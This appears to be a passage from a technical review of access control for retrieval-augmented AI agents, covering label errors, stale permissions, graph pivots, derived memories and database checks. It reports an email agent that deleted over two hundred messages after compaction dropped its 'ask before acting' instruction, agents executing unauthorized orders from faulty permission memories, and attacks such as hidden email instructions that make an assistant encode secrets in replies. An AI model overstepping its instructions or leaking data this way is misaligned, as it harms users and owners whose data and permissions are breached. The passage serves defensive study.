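A filter in the right place still gives wrong results when the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this with four language models. When the labels were correct, the filter blocked every document that the policy denied. When some labels were missing, a filter that admitted unlabelled items let through 12.5 per cent of the denied documents. Excluding unlabelled items blocked all the denied documents but made the answers to ordinary questions slightly worse. The models' scores for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from a range of 0.250–0.369 to 0.226–0.349.

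Excluding unlabelled items is an easy precaution, but it doesn't help when an item has the wrong label. In the test with wrong labels, 12.5 per cent of the denied documents got through again. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the percentage doesn't show how often a company's filter fails. The same test supports the earlier warning about clean answers. Every model received the same share of denied documents, but the share from which a model copied a long run of words varied from 12.5 per cent to zero. Someone who searched the answers for copied text would have judged at least one of the systems clean.

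A label can also get lost when the system cuts a document into passages. If a conversion program copies the reader list to the first passage of a board paper but not the other three, most of the paper enters the index without a label. Corkrean's design has a similar weak point, because the permission service can't look up permissions for a passage that has lost its document's identifier.

Copying and pasting causes a harder problem. Suppose an assistant pastes a table from the board paper into a wiki page that all staff can read. The pasted passage correctly gets the wiki page's label, so Bob's agent can now quote the board's figures, even though every program worked as designed. Whether this is an exposure depends on whether the policy restricts the file or the information in it, and few policies specify which.

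Some labels are accurate but too coarse. NHIMG, a consultancy on machine identities, notes that the same role can cover different documents depending on the customer or project, so checking only the role admits too much. For databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* separates the right to ask about an entity, such as a customer, from the right to use a source of data and the right to see a particular field. A sales assistant may be allowed to look up a customer but not to see the customer's credit limit, and a single label on the whole record can't express that difference.

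Counting the passages with an empty label field shows how many labels are missing. Comparing each passage's label with the current label on its source document finds labels that were lost or changed during copying. Neither check finds a document that its owner labelled wrongly, because the passage and the document then have the same label. To find that error, somebody has to read the document or notice it among the sources for a question where it doesn't belong.

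### Revoked permissions and deleted documents

A correct label in the index can become out of date. Suppose the index copies reader lists from the personnel department's system every midnight, and Carla leaves the department at noon. If she asks the agent about the office closure at three o'clock, a filter that relies on the copied lists still admits passage B. She could keep receiving the department's files until midnight.

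The delay depends on what the label contains. If B's label names the department instead of its members, and the program looks up Carla's department when she asks, her move takes effect at once. But if the owner of B moves B to a folder for the board, the department label is out of date, and her former colleagues can still retrieve the passage until the next copy. An operator therefore has to know how quickly the system registers both changes to people and changes to documents, because the two often reach it by different routes.

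Checking permissions at the time of a search solves the problem only if those permissions are up to date. According to OpenFGA's documentation, when an application indexes files kept in Google Drive, Confluence or SharePoint instead of managing its own documents, a synchronisation process copies the permissions from those services into OpenFGA. The application may then check every candidate against permissions that are hours old. NHIMG adds that an agent may run several searches in a row, reuse a cached answer, or search again after the policy has changed, so a check at the start of a task doesn't cover the rest of it.

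A tester can measure this delay by withdrawing a test user's access to one document, then repeating the same question until the document disappears from the context. The result applies only to the way the tester withdrew access, because removing the user from a group may take longer to have an effect than removing the user from the document.

Deleting a document doesn't always remove its vector either. Many vector indexes link each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links. Removing a vector would break its links, so the software often marks it as deleted and skips it in the results. According to Liu and colleagues, *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii and colleagues, 2026) showed that such vectors stay in the index until someone rebuilds it, and that an attacker who obtains them can turn them back into text.

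In one experiment, the recovered text scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of one text's wording appears in the same order in another. A defence based on changing keys reduced this score to zero. On clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 even without a defence because its decoder handled medical language badly, so a low score after adding a defence would not have shown that the defence worked.

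This attack uses the stored index, so it can succeed even if the deleted passage never enters the agent's context. A search could return the passage to the agent if someone restores a backup that lacks the deletion mark. OpenAI warns that a removed file can also appear in ordinary search results for a short time. The simplest check is to search for an exact sentence from the deleted document, since that passage would rank at or near the top if it were still available. Even if the passage doesn't appear, its vector may still be on the disk.

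### Approximate search under a filter

The formulas for the two orders assume that the search finds the true top *k*. In a small collection, the program can do this by comparing the request with every passage. Searches of large collections are usually approximate. In HNSW, a widely used index, the search starts at one vector and repeatedly moves to a linked neighbour that is closer to the request, keeping a list of the best passages it finds. It examines a small part of the index and normally finds nearly all of the best matches.

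A permission filter can leave such a search with too few results. Liu cites *Filtered Vector Search* (Chronis and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that filters on attributes break the assumptions about recall that approximate indexes rely on. Recall is the share of the right passages that a search finds. Suppose an index holds one million passages, Bob may read 1% of them, and a search examines 200. If permission is unrelated to subject, about two of the 200 will be open to him. A system meant to return ten passages will be about eight short, although Bob may read 10,000 passages and many of them could be useful.

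Removing forbidden passages from the search path can make the results worse, because those passages may be the only links between the starting point and some of the passages Bob may read. The search would then miss those passages, however relevant they are. The program can instead let the search move through forbidden passages without returning them. This preserves the links, but the forbidden passages then affect which permitted ones the search finds. For example, if the board deletes passage A, the search may take another path and return F instead of E.

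Filtering before ranking therefore guarantees noninterference only if both the search path and the scores are independent of the forbidden passages. The two memory systems that Liu built authorize every candidate before ranking, so a forbidden item never takes a place in the ranking. But their keyword scores can still depend on forbidden text, so Liu claims only the weaker form, slot noninterference. An exact search over the permitted passages at least makes the search path independent of the forbidden ones. For Bob, that means comparing the request with 10,000 passages, which takes a modern computer very little time. It is less attractive for an employee who may read 900,000, because it requires 90 times as many comparisons. Another solution is to keep separate indexes for groups with different rights, but shared documents must then be stored several times.

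These faults reduce what Bob receives but don't expose anything by themselves, so complaints about leaks will never reveal them. An engineer can find them by taking a sample of real requests, comparing each with every admissible passage, and counting how many of the true best matches the fast search missed. Users with few rights need a separate count, because an average over all employees would mostly reflect people who can read a great deal, for whom the filter hardly matters.

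### Graph search that steps over a boundary

Some systems add a second stage after the vector search. They keep a graph that links the people, places and projects in the documents to the passages that mention them. After the vector search finds a few passages, the program follows their links to related material that uses different words. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several documents.

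It also creates a way around the filter. Suppose the vector search correctly returns passage C, an announcement to all staff about a review of the Leeds lease. The graph links C to "Leeds office", and "Leeds office" to passage A, the board's closure plan. If the program checks permissions only on the results of the vector search, A enters Bob's context as related material, even though each part of the system worked correctly.

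Thornton's *Retrieval Pivot* (2026) examines this step from a permitted item to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes that paper mainly as work on defence, with an attack that extracts private knowledge as a secondary contribution. The survey also lists other attacks that explore neighbourhoods in a graph to recover as much unknown content as possible. The obvious defence is to check every item the search reaches, including those reached through links.

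That check again depends on labels. According to Liu and colleagues, Thornton's work shows that defences for systems combining vector and graph search remain vulnerable when random errors affect 5 to 10 per cent of the documents' labels. A short calculation shows why a graph makes such errors more costly. Suppose each forbidden item has a probability *p* of carrying a label that wrongly opens it, independently of the others. If a search reaches *n* forbidden items, the probability that at least one gets through is

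1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, a search that reaches one forbidden item has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. A search that follows links to ten forbidden items has a 40 per cent chance of exposing at least one, which rises to 65 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent. These figures only illustrate how the risk grows, because real errors tend to come in groups, such as when someone sets the wrong permissions on a whole folder. Still, an error rate that seemed tolerable for plain document search may be too high once the operator adds a graph.

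A developer can recognise this failure by comparing the vector search results with the finished context. If a forbidden passage is in the context but not in the results, a link or some other later step brought it in. The developer can check whether it was a link by setting the number of links the program may follow to zero and asking the question again.

### Permissions guessed by a model

All the systems so far apply a rule to a label, even if the label is old or wrong. Some designers instead use a language model to judge what a user should see, often because their documents have no usable labels. Liu and colleagues describe one such system, ARBITER (Lorenzo and colleagues, 2025), which filters by role. It was right on 85 per cent of 389 queries, with an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

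F1 combines two kinds of mistake. If "admit" is the positive decision, then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of items the filter rightly admits, *FP* the number it wrongly admits, and *FN* the number it wrongly refuses. Eighty right admissions and 20 mistakes give an F1 of 0.89 whether all 20 mistakes are exposures or all 20 are needless refusals. The score therefore can't tell an operator how much forbidden material got through. An accuracy of 85 per cent over 389 queries means about 58 wrong decisions, and for a claim of soundness one exposure among them is enough. The comparison does show that on this test the model brought no gain over a much simpler method.

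How a user phrases a request can also affect the result. Liu and colleagues cite Byun and colleagues (2025), whose filter for confidential company information missed about a quarter of the cases it should have caught (a recall of 74.35 per cent) when users left out project names. An employee who asks about "the northern office plan" instead of using its code name can get past such a filter without meaning to.

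Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested how well several families of language models apply rules about roles. Adding a separate verification step reduced how many requests the models wrongly permitted, and further training gave a better balance between safety and usefulness. But every system they tested became less reliable as the policies grew longer and more complex. Real companies have such policies, with exceptions for projects, regions and temporary staff.

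A model that judges access also needs the right rule, and some systems find it by relevance retrieval. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) tested this with seven queries, each describing the condition in one of seven access rules. The search ranked the correct rule first for six queries and in the top three for all seven. This is an easy test, with only seven rules to choose from, and a system that read only the top result would still have used the wrong rule once. A search that misses a document usually leads to an incomplete answer, but one that misses a rule may leave the model to decide on the basis of "managers may read salary files" without the exception for files under investigation.

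A search by relevance can also miss revocations. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of how agents keep track of revocable permissions, notes that a search by shared words may not return later revocations. For example, a grant of access to the Leeds files may match a request for them word for word, while the message that withdrew it mentions only that Carla's secondment has ended. In another part of the study, a model that could choose whether to consult a trusted decision on the current request judged 29 of 32 pairs of cases correctly. It judged all 32 correctly when the program supplied the decision every time, which supports always supplying it.

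*Authorization Before Retrieval* goes further and keeps the access decision outside the language model. A model may help people write, analyse and review a policy, but an ordinary program must apply it and give the same result for the same inputs. A tester can check a product for this fairly easily by keeping the user, the time and the documents fixed and asking for the same forbidden item in twenty different wordings. If the wording alone changes what the user may see, the product is not applying a fixed rule.

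## How else can forbidden material reach the context?

A permission filter controls only what the search returns, even if it gives the same decision for all twenty wordings. Memory entries, database results and messages from other agents reach the context by other routes, and much of that text has no label for a filter to check. A single store can also offer more than one route. Liu cites a shared memory service whose developers found that requesting an entry by its identifier could bypass the limits between groups within one customer.

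### Summaries and merged memories

A derived item is a text that a model or program makes from earlier items, such as a summary or a memory entry. Suppose Dana works in personnel and sits on the board, so she may read passages A and B about the office closure, while Bob may read neither. She asks the agent to summarise them, and the agent saves the summary in a memory that the whole company shares. Because the summary is a new text, neither passage's reader list automatically applies to it. If the program stores it without a label, Bob's next question about the office could bring both secrets into his context, even though the document filter worked correctly for both of them.

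The cautious rule is that people may read the summary only if they may read every source:

Readers(summary) = Readers(A) ∩ Readers(B).

That leaves only people who belong to both groups, such as Dana. An agent running under its own account could even write a summary that no employee may read. Merging the two lists instead would let the whole personnel department read the board's plan.

This intersection is one of four treatments in Liu's memory system for personal agents. The system lets an item into the context only if one of the item's authorized audiences includes every viewer. In the earlier example, the audience for the new deadline was the owner, Alice and Bob, and the audience for Alice's job search was only the owner and Alice. Now the agent is about to save both facts in a single note, "Alice's deadline has moved to Friday, and she is looking for another job."

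| Treatment | What the memory gains | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep separate | One note on the deadline and one on the job search | Owner, Alice and Bob see the first; owner and Alice see the second |
| Intersect the audiences | The merged note | Owner and Alice |
| Release by explicit decision | The merged note, with a grant for the group | Owner, Alice and Bob |
| Suppress | Nothing | Nobody |

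Keeping the notes separate is the best choice here, because Bob can still recall the deadline. But some texts can't be split. If the agent concludes that Alice wants the work finished before she hands in her notice, that conclusion depends on both facts, so the system gives it the intersection of the two facts' audiences. Merging never widens an audience, because anyone who passes the check for the merged note would also have passed it for each source.

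A release needs an authenticated decision about that particular note. Earlier releases of its sources don't count. If a grant had already opened the job search to the owner and Bob, the merged note would still start with the owner and Alice as its audience. Liu's reason is that the new note might outlive the grant. The system suppresses a note when it can't establish all the sources, or when a source was accessible only through a grant. If the agent recalls the job search in a chat with Bob under that grant, it may use the fact in that chat but may not save a summary based on it.

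Liu compared intersection with blanket suppression in eight matched cases, covering four kinds of derivation on each of two memory systems. Intersection kept the derived item available in all eight, and suppression in none. However, suppression scores zero by definition, and eight constructed cases don't give a rate for real use. "Available" meant that a direct lookup found the item, but a search ranked it first in only four of the eight cases. When Liu built the same rules into an existing agent, the agent wrongly declined to answer in all five attempts at one of the intersection scenarios.

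The label is right only if the list of sources is complete. Liu has a program, rather than the model, record which items the model received when it wrote the summary, and the program computes the audience from those items. If one model call receives both facts and writes two notes, both facts are sources of each note, even if the note on the deadline never mentions the job search. To keep the notes separate, the program has to call the model once for each audience.

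Intersection also gets stricter as sources are added. A weekly digest of conversations with ten people could end up readable only by the owner, and a developer who finds such digests useless will be tempted to relax the rule.

Liu's rule also requires deletion to follow the same chain, though Liu did not evaluate this part. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, says that a derived text should have no wider scope than its sources and should keep the record of where it came from, and that a deletion should reach every copy and summary. The survey observes that nothing in present agents prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived store. Across the 435 works it coded, research concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or discarding it.

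### Shared conversations

If Dana asks about the office closure in a chat that Bob can read, a filter that checks only Dana's rights admits A, B and C, exactly what an unfiltered search returned for Bob. Each item passed a correct check, but the system checked the wrong set of people. With *P* for everyone who takes part, the reading rule should be

Adm(*P*, *t*) = ⋂ Read(*u*, *t*) over every *u* in *P*.

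For Dana and Bob together this gives {C, E, F}. Passage D drops out as well, because only Bob's team may read it.

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that companies should enforce this rule whenever several people are involved. In its main example, Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, and the assistant searches her mailbox for useful material. Alice may read everything it finds, but Bob will receive the reply. So before the model gets any retrieved text, the system should check that Alice, Bob and anyone copied on the message may read it. For a document with several authors, it should check everyone who can read the document.

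If an item fails the check and the assistant sends replies by itself, the paper requires the system to leave the item out. If Alice reviews each draft, the system may instead ask for her explicit consent to use the item. She has to consent to the item itself, because reading the finished draft is a weak safeguard. The same paper shows that a sender can hide instructions in an email that make the assistant encode confidential information in a reply that looks harmless.

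The rule's drawback is clearest when Alice writes to someone outside the company. Bob, as an outsider, may read almost none of her mail, files or calendar, so almost nothing is admissible. Yet many emails are meant to tell people things they can't look up themselves. An assistant that follows the rule can't propose a meeting time from Alice's private calendar unless she approves it, and if it asks her about every item, she will soon approve without reading. A company could reduce these questions by deciding in advance that free and busy times may go to anyone, which is a release decision like Liu's, applied to a whole class of items.

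Bhatt and colleagues also extend the rule to models that a company has trained further on its own documents. Everyone in the conversation must have the right to read every document used in that training, or the system must use a general model instead. This addresses material that could reach users through the model's training, which a check of the context would miss. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product implements the training part of the proposal. For retrieval, Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule but don't measure how much useful material it would exclude.

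Liu also measured what happens when participants' identities are uncertain, using seven kinds of faulty evidence, including stale, conflicting and forged evidence. A policy that proceeded despite the uncertainty exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Three more cautious policies exposed none, but they withheld material that viewers had a right to see in 11 to 27 of 43 probes, compared with one for the first policy. Shared documents pose another problem because they can gain readers later. The assistant may correctly check the current readers and write a paragraph that draws on the personnel files, but Alice may then share the document with forty more colleagues. The paragraph needs its own label, or nobody will know that the new readers should not see it.

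### Database results

The answers to many questions aren't in any document. To find how many open orders a customer has, the agent writes a database query, a program runs it, and the number goes into the context. The number has no reader list, so the permission check has to apply to the query.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* separates rights to the entity, the data source and the field, and each right requires its own check on that query. If a sales assistant asks about a customer called Acme, the system must identify which of several similarly named customers she means before it can check her rights to that customer. If only one field is forbidden, the system can mask it and show her the rest of the record.

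The paper places all these checks outside the language model and repeats them where the query runs. The second check matters because the model writes the query. If the model joins two tables on the wrong column, for instance by matching account numbers with similar-looking service identifiers, the database may attach another customer's rows to Acme. A check on the original request alone would not detect this error, because the request was for permitted data.

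In a test on invented data, two agents handled the same 21 questions for four kinds of user. The first turned each question directly into a query and committed seven policy violations, while the second, which added the checks, committed none. The second also correctly answered or refused 95 per cent of the questions, compared with 43 per cent for the first. The agents were equally accurate on the questions they both answered, so the gain came from refusing the right requests, not from better queries. Both agents received the same correct interpretation of each question, which removed a source of error that a real agent would face. The test is also too small to estimate how often such a system fails.

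### Cached results and the columns behind them

Database queries take time, so agents often save the results for reuse. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes how this can undo a correct permission check. A finance agent combines customers' incomes with their purchases to find high-value customers. It saves a list of 12,400 customer numbers in a memory it shares with the marketing agent, which is not allowed to see incomes. When the marketing agent asks for high-value customers, it receives the saved list. Every customer on the list was chosen partly by income, but a content filter finds nothing wrong because the list contains no income figures.

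Their remedy is to save each result with its lineage, a record of the tables and columns that the query used. If the query's steps used the column sets *C*₁ to *Cₖ*, and *S* is the company's list of sensitive columns, the label of a result *a* is

*S*(*a*) = (*C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Cₖ*) ∩ *S*.

The memory gives the result to a department only if that department may read every column in *S*(*a*). Otherwise it checks the next most recent result with the same name. If no result passes, the agent runs a new query within its own permissions. This follows the intersection rule, because a reader needs permission for everything that went into the result.

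Sangaraju and Vissa simulated a memory that ignored lineage and measured leak rates of 18.8 per cent on a small database and 25.5 per cent on a larger standard one. With complete lineage the rate was zero, which, as they rightly say, follows from the rule itself. However, agents could then reuse saved results for about 82 per cent of requests, down from 96 per cent. The leak rates depend on how the simulation mixed sensitive and ordinary queries, so they don't predict what a company would find.

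When only half of each step's columns were recorded, the small database's leak rate was 16.3 per cent, almost as high as with no lineage at all. The leaks stopped once the record was 75 per cent complete for the small database and 90 per cent complete for the larger one.

A program can extract the columns from the text of each query, so the agent doesn't have to report them. In a trial with a real agent and nine requests between departments, this produced no leaks. But companies often query a view, a saved query that behaves like a table. Unless the extractor also has the view's definition, it records only the view's name, such as "v_customer_summary", and misses an income column behind it. Sangaraju and Vissa argue that the only harm is blocking too much, because the system treats a failed extraction as if the query touched every sensitive column. That doesn't seem right for views, because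 the extraction succeeds and returns a harmless-looking name, which doesn't trigger the precaution.

The rule also depends on the list *S* being complete. If a data team computes a risk score from income and stores it as a new column, the rule allows results based on the score unless someone has recorded that it came from income. The rule can also be too strict. It blocks the count of 12,400 as well as the list of customers, although the count reveals almost nothing about anyone's income. An operator who wants to share such totals has to release them explicitly.

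### Hand-offs and context compaction

Large tasks often involve several agents. An agent with Dana's rights might read the personnel department's passage and send a paragraph about it to another agent, which is preparing a notice for all staff. That paragraph is a derived item. If the first agent sends it as plain text, the second agent can't tell that it came from a restricted source, and the second agent's own searches could all pass an audit.

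Sangaraju and Vissa cite the AgentLeak benchmark, in which messages between agents leaked sensitive data at a rate of 68.8 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent for final outputs. An audit of the outputs alone would have missed 41.7 per cent of the privacy violations. This gap is a good reason to check messages when one agent passes them to another, although whether each leak counts as an exposure depends on what the receiving agent was entitled to see. The program can send the label and source identifiers with the text, and treat the receiving agent as a viewer. Liu's rule already allows this, since its participants may be people or agents.

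Context compaction, in which a model summarises a long conversation to make room, is also a derivation. The summary's sources are everything in the old context, including tool results and documents that the program admitted for the people present at the time. If Bob joins the conversation afterwards, the program can withhold an old document from him, but it can't easily remove that document's content from the summary. It would have to discard the summary and write a new one from the items that Bob may see.

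Compaction can also remove the rules themselves. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a February 2026 newspaper report about an email agent whose owner had told it to ask before acting. The instruction disappeared during compaction, and the agent deleted over two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review. That instruction concerned actions, but a restriction on reading could disappear in the same way if it exists only as a sentence in the context, while a label that the program stores outside the text would survive.

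### Memory that misstates permissions

Cerruti and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent keeps track of permissions in its own memory. One model, the writer, read an invented organisation's messages and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model, the executor, received a request and the memory, but not the messages. A hidden ledger held the true permissions. The study covered seven writers and two executors, with tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance.

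In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record does not grant permission, but the writer copies the category into its memory, and the executor then places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

Such errors were common when the writer updated a structured memory a little at a time. The executors carried out 26.6 per cent of the unauthorized requests in procurement, 10.5 per cent in cybersecurity and 45.9 per cent in finance. When the writer saw the whole history at once, none of these rates exceeded 1.5 per cent. The unauthorized actions resulted mainly from errors in the memory. When the memory wrongly permitted an action, the executors performed it in 99.0 per cent of trials. After the researchers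 replaced the memory with a correct one, the executors did so in one of 390 trials.

An obvious defence is to check sources, so the researchers deleted every stored permission that cited anyone without the power to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague and were deleted too. The filtered memory still authorized 149 of 2,772 unauthorized requests (5.4 per cent), almost all of them in cybersecurity. These permissions came from people who had the power to grant them, but the memory recorded the wrong scope or omitted a later revocation. In the cybersecurity cases, a duty officer had typically replaced the whole list of permissions, but the writer's update was too long or malformed, so the program kept the old list.

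The study concerns permission to act, and its percentages don't measure how often agents read forbidden files. The same mechanism applies wherever an agent relies on its memory to determine who may read what. For example, the note "Bob may see the Leeds files" may accurately record what the head of personnel wrote in March, and it will pass a check of its source even though she withdrew the permission in May. The remedy is again to consult the live permission service instead of the memory.

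If a system has to keep permissions in memory, it can rebuild them from the original messages at intervals. Rebuilding after every third block of messages cut the average rate of unauthorized actions from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent without reducing legitimate ones. In a small procurement test, however, the rate was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came last and 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed it.

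### Permitted items that together reveal a secret

Suppose a company lets managers see average salaries but not individual ones. A manager's agent finds that the five people in a team earn £50,000 on average. After Carla leaves, the other four average £47,500. Carla's salary was therefore

5 × 50,000 − 4 × 47,500 = £60,000.

Both averages were permitted, and the agent needed no forbidden item to work out the forbidden figure.

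The same can happen with documents. Suppose passage C tells all staff that the Leeds lease ends in June, passage D assigns Bob's team new desks in York from July, and passage E mentions that the Leeds canteen contract will not continue. Bob is allowed to read all three. None of them mentions the Leeds closure, but an agent that receives them together can easily infer it and tell him.

No item-by-item policy can forbid this. If C, D and E are each admissible, soundness allows any combination of them. To allow each passage but not all three together, the policy would have to list permitted sets of items, and someone would have to foresee which combinations are dangerous. Noninterference doesn't help either, because the context is the same whether or not the board's passage A exists. An operator could truthfully claim that Bob's agent saw only permitted data, even though the agent told him about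 the closure.

Data can also be combined across several calls. Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge that their check considers one retrieval at a time, so a department can ask for several permitted results and work out a forbidden column from them. Two departments with different rights could also exchange their results outside the system. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend auditing how people use the results and adding differential privacy, a method that puts random noise into statistics so that no single person's record changes them much. Noise can protect Carla's salary, but it is less useful for secrets that spread over many records. As Bhatt and colleagues point out when discussing training data, hiding a whole group of related records takes so much noise that the results lose their value. Noise also would not stop Bob's agent from reading C, D and E and drawing the obvious conclusion.

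## Can a system be built so that forbidden material cannot enter?

No rule that judges items one at a time can stop Bob's agent from combining passages C, D and E. Keeping passages A and B out of his context is a narrower task, and several research groups have designed systems that should make such an exposure impossible. They argue that if every item must pass a check before entering the context, and the check admits only what the policy allows, then the context can contain only allowed items.

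This argument doesn't depend on how the language model behaves. The model may misread the question or obey an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, but it can't reveal text it never received. Relying on the model to enforce the rule gives much weaker protection. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) includes a small test in which models wrote database queries for users whose roles gave them access to only some rows. DeepSeek-Coder had a violation rate of 50.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 2.8 per cent, so neither achieved soundness.

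### Liu's guarantee and its trusted base

Liu states the argument as a proposition about an agent's memory. Let Impl(*V*, *t*) be the set of items that the running program actually admits for viewers *V* at time *t*. If the trusted base is correct, and every path from memory to the context goes through the check, then

Impl(*V*, *t*) ⊆ Adm(*V*, *t*).

The proof is short. Every item in the context must have passed the check, which used one fixed snapshot of the permissions. An item passes only if it is current and at least one of its authorized audiences includes every viewer, which is the definition of an admissible item. Completeness follows similarly, because the check tries each authorized audience in turn and so finds any that would admit the item.

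The proof is short because its assumptions cover most of what is needed to keep forbidden material out. The table lists the parts of the trusted base and, for each, an invented error that would show Bob the note about Alice's job search.

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true | An error that exposes the note |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Each address, account or phone number leads to the right person | Bob takes over Alice's old work phone, and the agent still treats the number as hers |
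| Origin records | The program knows which items each summary came from | A summary of Alice's private chat lists only the group chat as its source |
| Labels | The stored audience matches the people who were present | A software update resets the note's audience to "public" |
| Grants | Each grant reflects a real decision about that item | The program attaches a grant for the deadline to the job search |
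| The check | The program compares viewers and audiences correctly | A programmer reverses the comparison, so the note passes in a group chat with Alice and Bob |
| Use on every path | No route from memory to the context avoids the check | The agent fetches the note by its identifier, and nobody put a check there |

The model, the ranking and the stored text are outside the trusted base. Stored text can be untrusted because the program sets an item's audience from the people present, not from the item's text. If a stranger sends the agent an email with text stating that everyone may see it, that text does not affect who may see it. The email can still contain lies, and Liu's guarantee does not protect against those.

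In the phone example, the program looks up Bob's number, finds Alice and admits the note. A log of the decision would look correct, since it would name Alice as the viewer. Liu lists forged identities and wrong lookups as failures the design does not defend against. When the system is unsure of the viewer's identity, it admits only public items, so doubt is less dangerous than a confident mistake.

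Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested search with and without a filter. They put 300 documents from three invented customers into one shared store and asked 300 questions, each aimed at another customer's documents. Without the filter, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions returned at least one such document, while with it none did. They also sent 90 requests containing manipulative instructions, such as attempts to exploit a debugging mode. The filtered search returned nothing forbidden, while the unfiltered versions leaked on 56 and 72 of the requests.

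Leakage was zero with the filter, whether the agent's loop ran on the customer's computer or on the server. But a program on the customer's computer chooses which search function to call, and a tampered version can call the unfiltered one, which returns leakage to 100 per cent. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the whole loop on the server, which added about three seconds to each request in their tests. Their leakage test used an honest client, so it could not distinguish the two arrangements. To do that, an auditor has to find out which search functions a client can reach.

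### Liu's experiment

Liu tested the guarantee on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Each history contained facts that some viewers were entitled to see, and many also contained similar facts about other people, which competed for the same places in the search results. Liu built two guarded memories, one a flat store and the other a graph of relationships. They shared policy code but had separate storage and queries.

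Recall@5 is the share of the evidence viewers were entitled to see that appeared among the first five results.

| Design | Contexts | Contexts with forbidden items | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without a filter | 100,000 | 82,266 | 0.674 |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 60,000 | 0 | 0.740 |
| The two guarded memories together | 200,000 | 0 | 0.972 |

The unfiltered search placed 220,385 forbidden items in those 82,266 contexts. The count for the guarded memories was zero, which the proof guarantees if the code is correct. The zero is therefore evidence only that the code contains no mistake that these histories would reveal. Liu's differential and mutation tests also support this, but they ran on an earlier version of the code. The version used in the experiment passed a smaller set of 30 checks.

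The recall figures are more informative, because the proof does not determine them. The security check improved the search results here, though one might expect it to exclude some useful ones. On a question about a fact that had changed over time, the unfiltered search had a recall of 0.974 with no competing facts and 0.616 with eight. The guarded memories stayed at 0.974 throughout, because facts about other people never entered their rankings. They also did better than separate memories, which lose whatever a viewer heard in a different conversation.

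Liu also predicted that the guarded memories would lead to fewer answers in which a fact about the wrong person replaced the right one. The joint hypothesis required both this reduction and better recall, but the experiment did not establish the reduction. The unfiltered search produced 7 such answers out of 9,984, and the guarded memories produced none out of 9,965 and 9,966. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 0.0007. Liu's preplanned statistical test subtracts a safety margin of at least 0.0017, so it could not have confirmed an effect this small. In a simpler test that Liu added afterwards, all seven differences favoured the guarded memories (*p* = 0.0078). This result justifies repeating the study with harder questions, but it cannot replace the planned result.

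The work is a preprint by a single author. One program generated all the histories, one model wrote the answers, and one ranker ordered the results by matching words, without embeddings. The 82 per cent therefore applies to those generated histories, not to any company's memory. AI systems graded the answers, and Liu had not yet run the planned audit of their consistency. Liu also tried 2,549 questions from existing public collections, but these contained no competing facts from other audiences, and even the unfiltered search exposed nothing. These results show that the guarded memories find ordinary evidence as well as the others do, but they do not test whether the guarded memories prevent leaks.

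### Filters inside the database

A company can also place the check inside the database that holds the documents. *HONEYBEE* (2025), a paper on access control for vector databases, describes row-level security, a built-in feature of PostgreSQL and SQL Server. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it whenever someone reads the table. Suppose Bob's agent sends this query for the three nearest passages:

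`SELECT text FROM passages ORDER BY distance LIMIT 3`

The database runs the agent's query as if it also contained the condition that Bob belongs to a group allowed to read the row. The agent can't leave the condition out, because the agent never writes it. The rule also applies when the query is badly written. If a model joins two tables on the wrong column, the answer may be nonsense, but it won't include rows that Bob isn't allowed to read.

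*Compliance in Databases* (2026) compares this with three other methods in PostgreSQL: sending the user's query to views that already include the policy, rewriting the query to add the policy, and wrapping the policy in a stored function. All three depend on a step outside the table, so a query that skips that step reads everything unless the administrator also blocks direct access.

Row-level security depends on the database having the correct user for each request. Many agents connect through one shared account and set the user's name with each request. If the program reuses a connection without updating the name, the next user gets the previous user's rows. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and, by default, a table's owner from these rules, so a test under one account may not show what the agent's actual account can read. The trial of 1,000 queries in which row-level security reduced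 leakage to zero is encouraging, but each operator still has to check these settings.

Hidden rows can also affect how long a query takes. PostgreSQL normally applies the policy before any condition the user wrote, so that the user's condition never touches a hidden row. To save time, it may first run operations that its developers have marked as leakproof, meaning that they have no directly visible side effects. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows how an attacker can use the resulting timing differences to learn whether a hidden row exists, and then extends the method to reconstruct whole rows. The design is still sound in the sense used here, because no forbidden row enters the context as a search result. But an agent that can write its own queries and time them could work out what the rows contain.

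In document search, the equivalent of row-level security is to filter within the vector search, so that the database ranks only permitted passages. Arceo and Narsing measured what happens when a database can't do this and the program filters the results afterwards. The program fetched five times as many passages as it needed. Recall@5 was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, but fell to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Leakage stayed at zero throughout, so someone who monitored only leaks would have missed the loss of recall.

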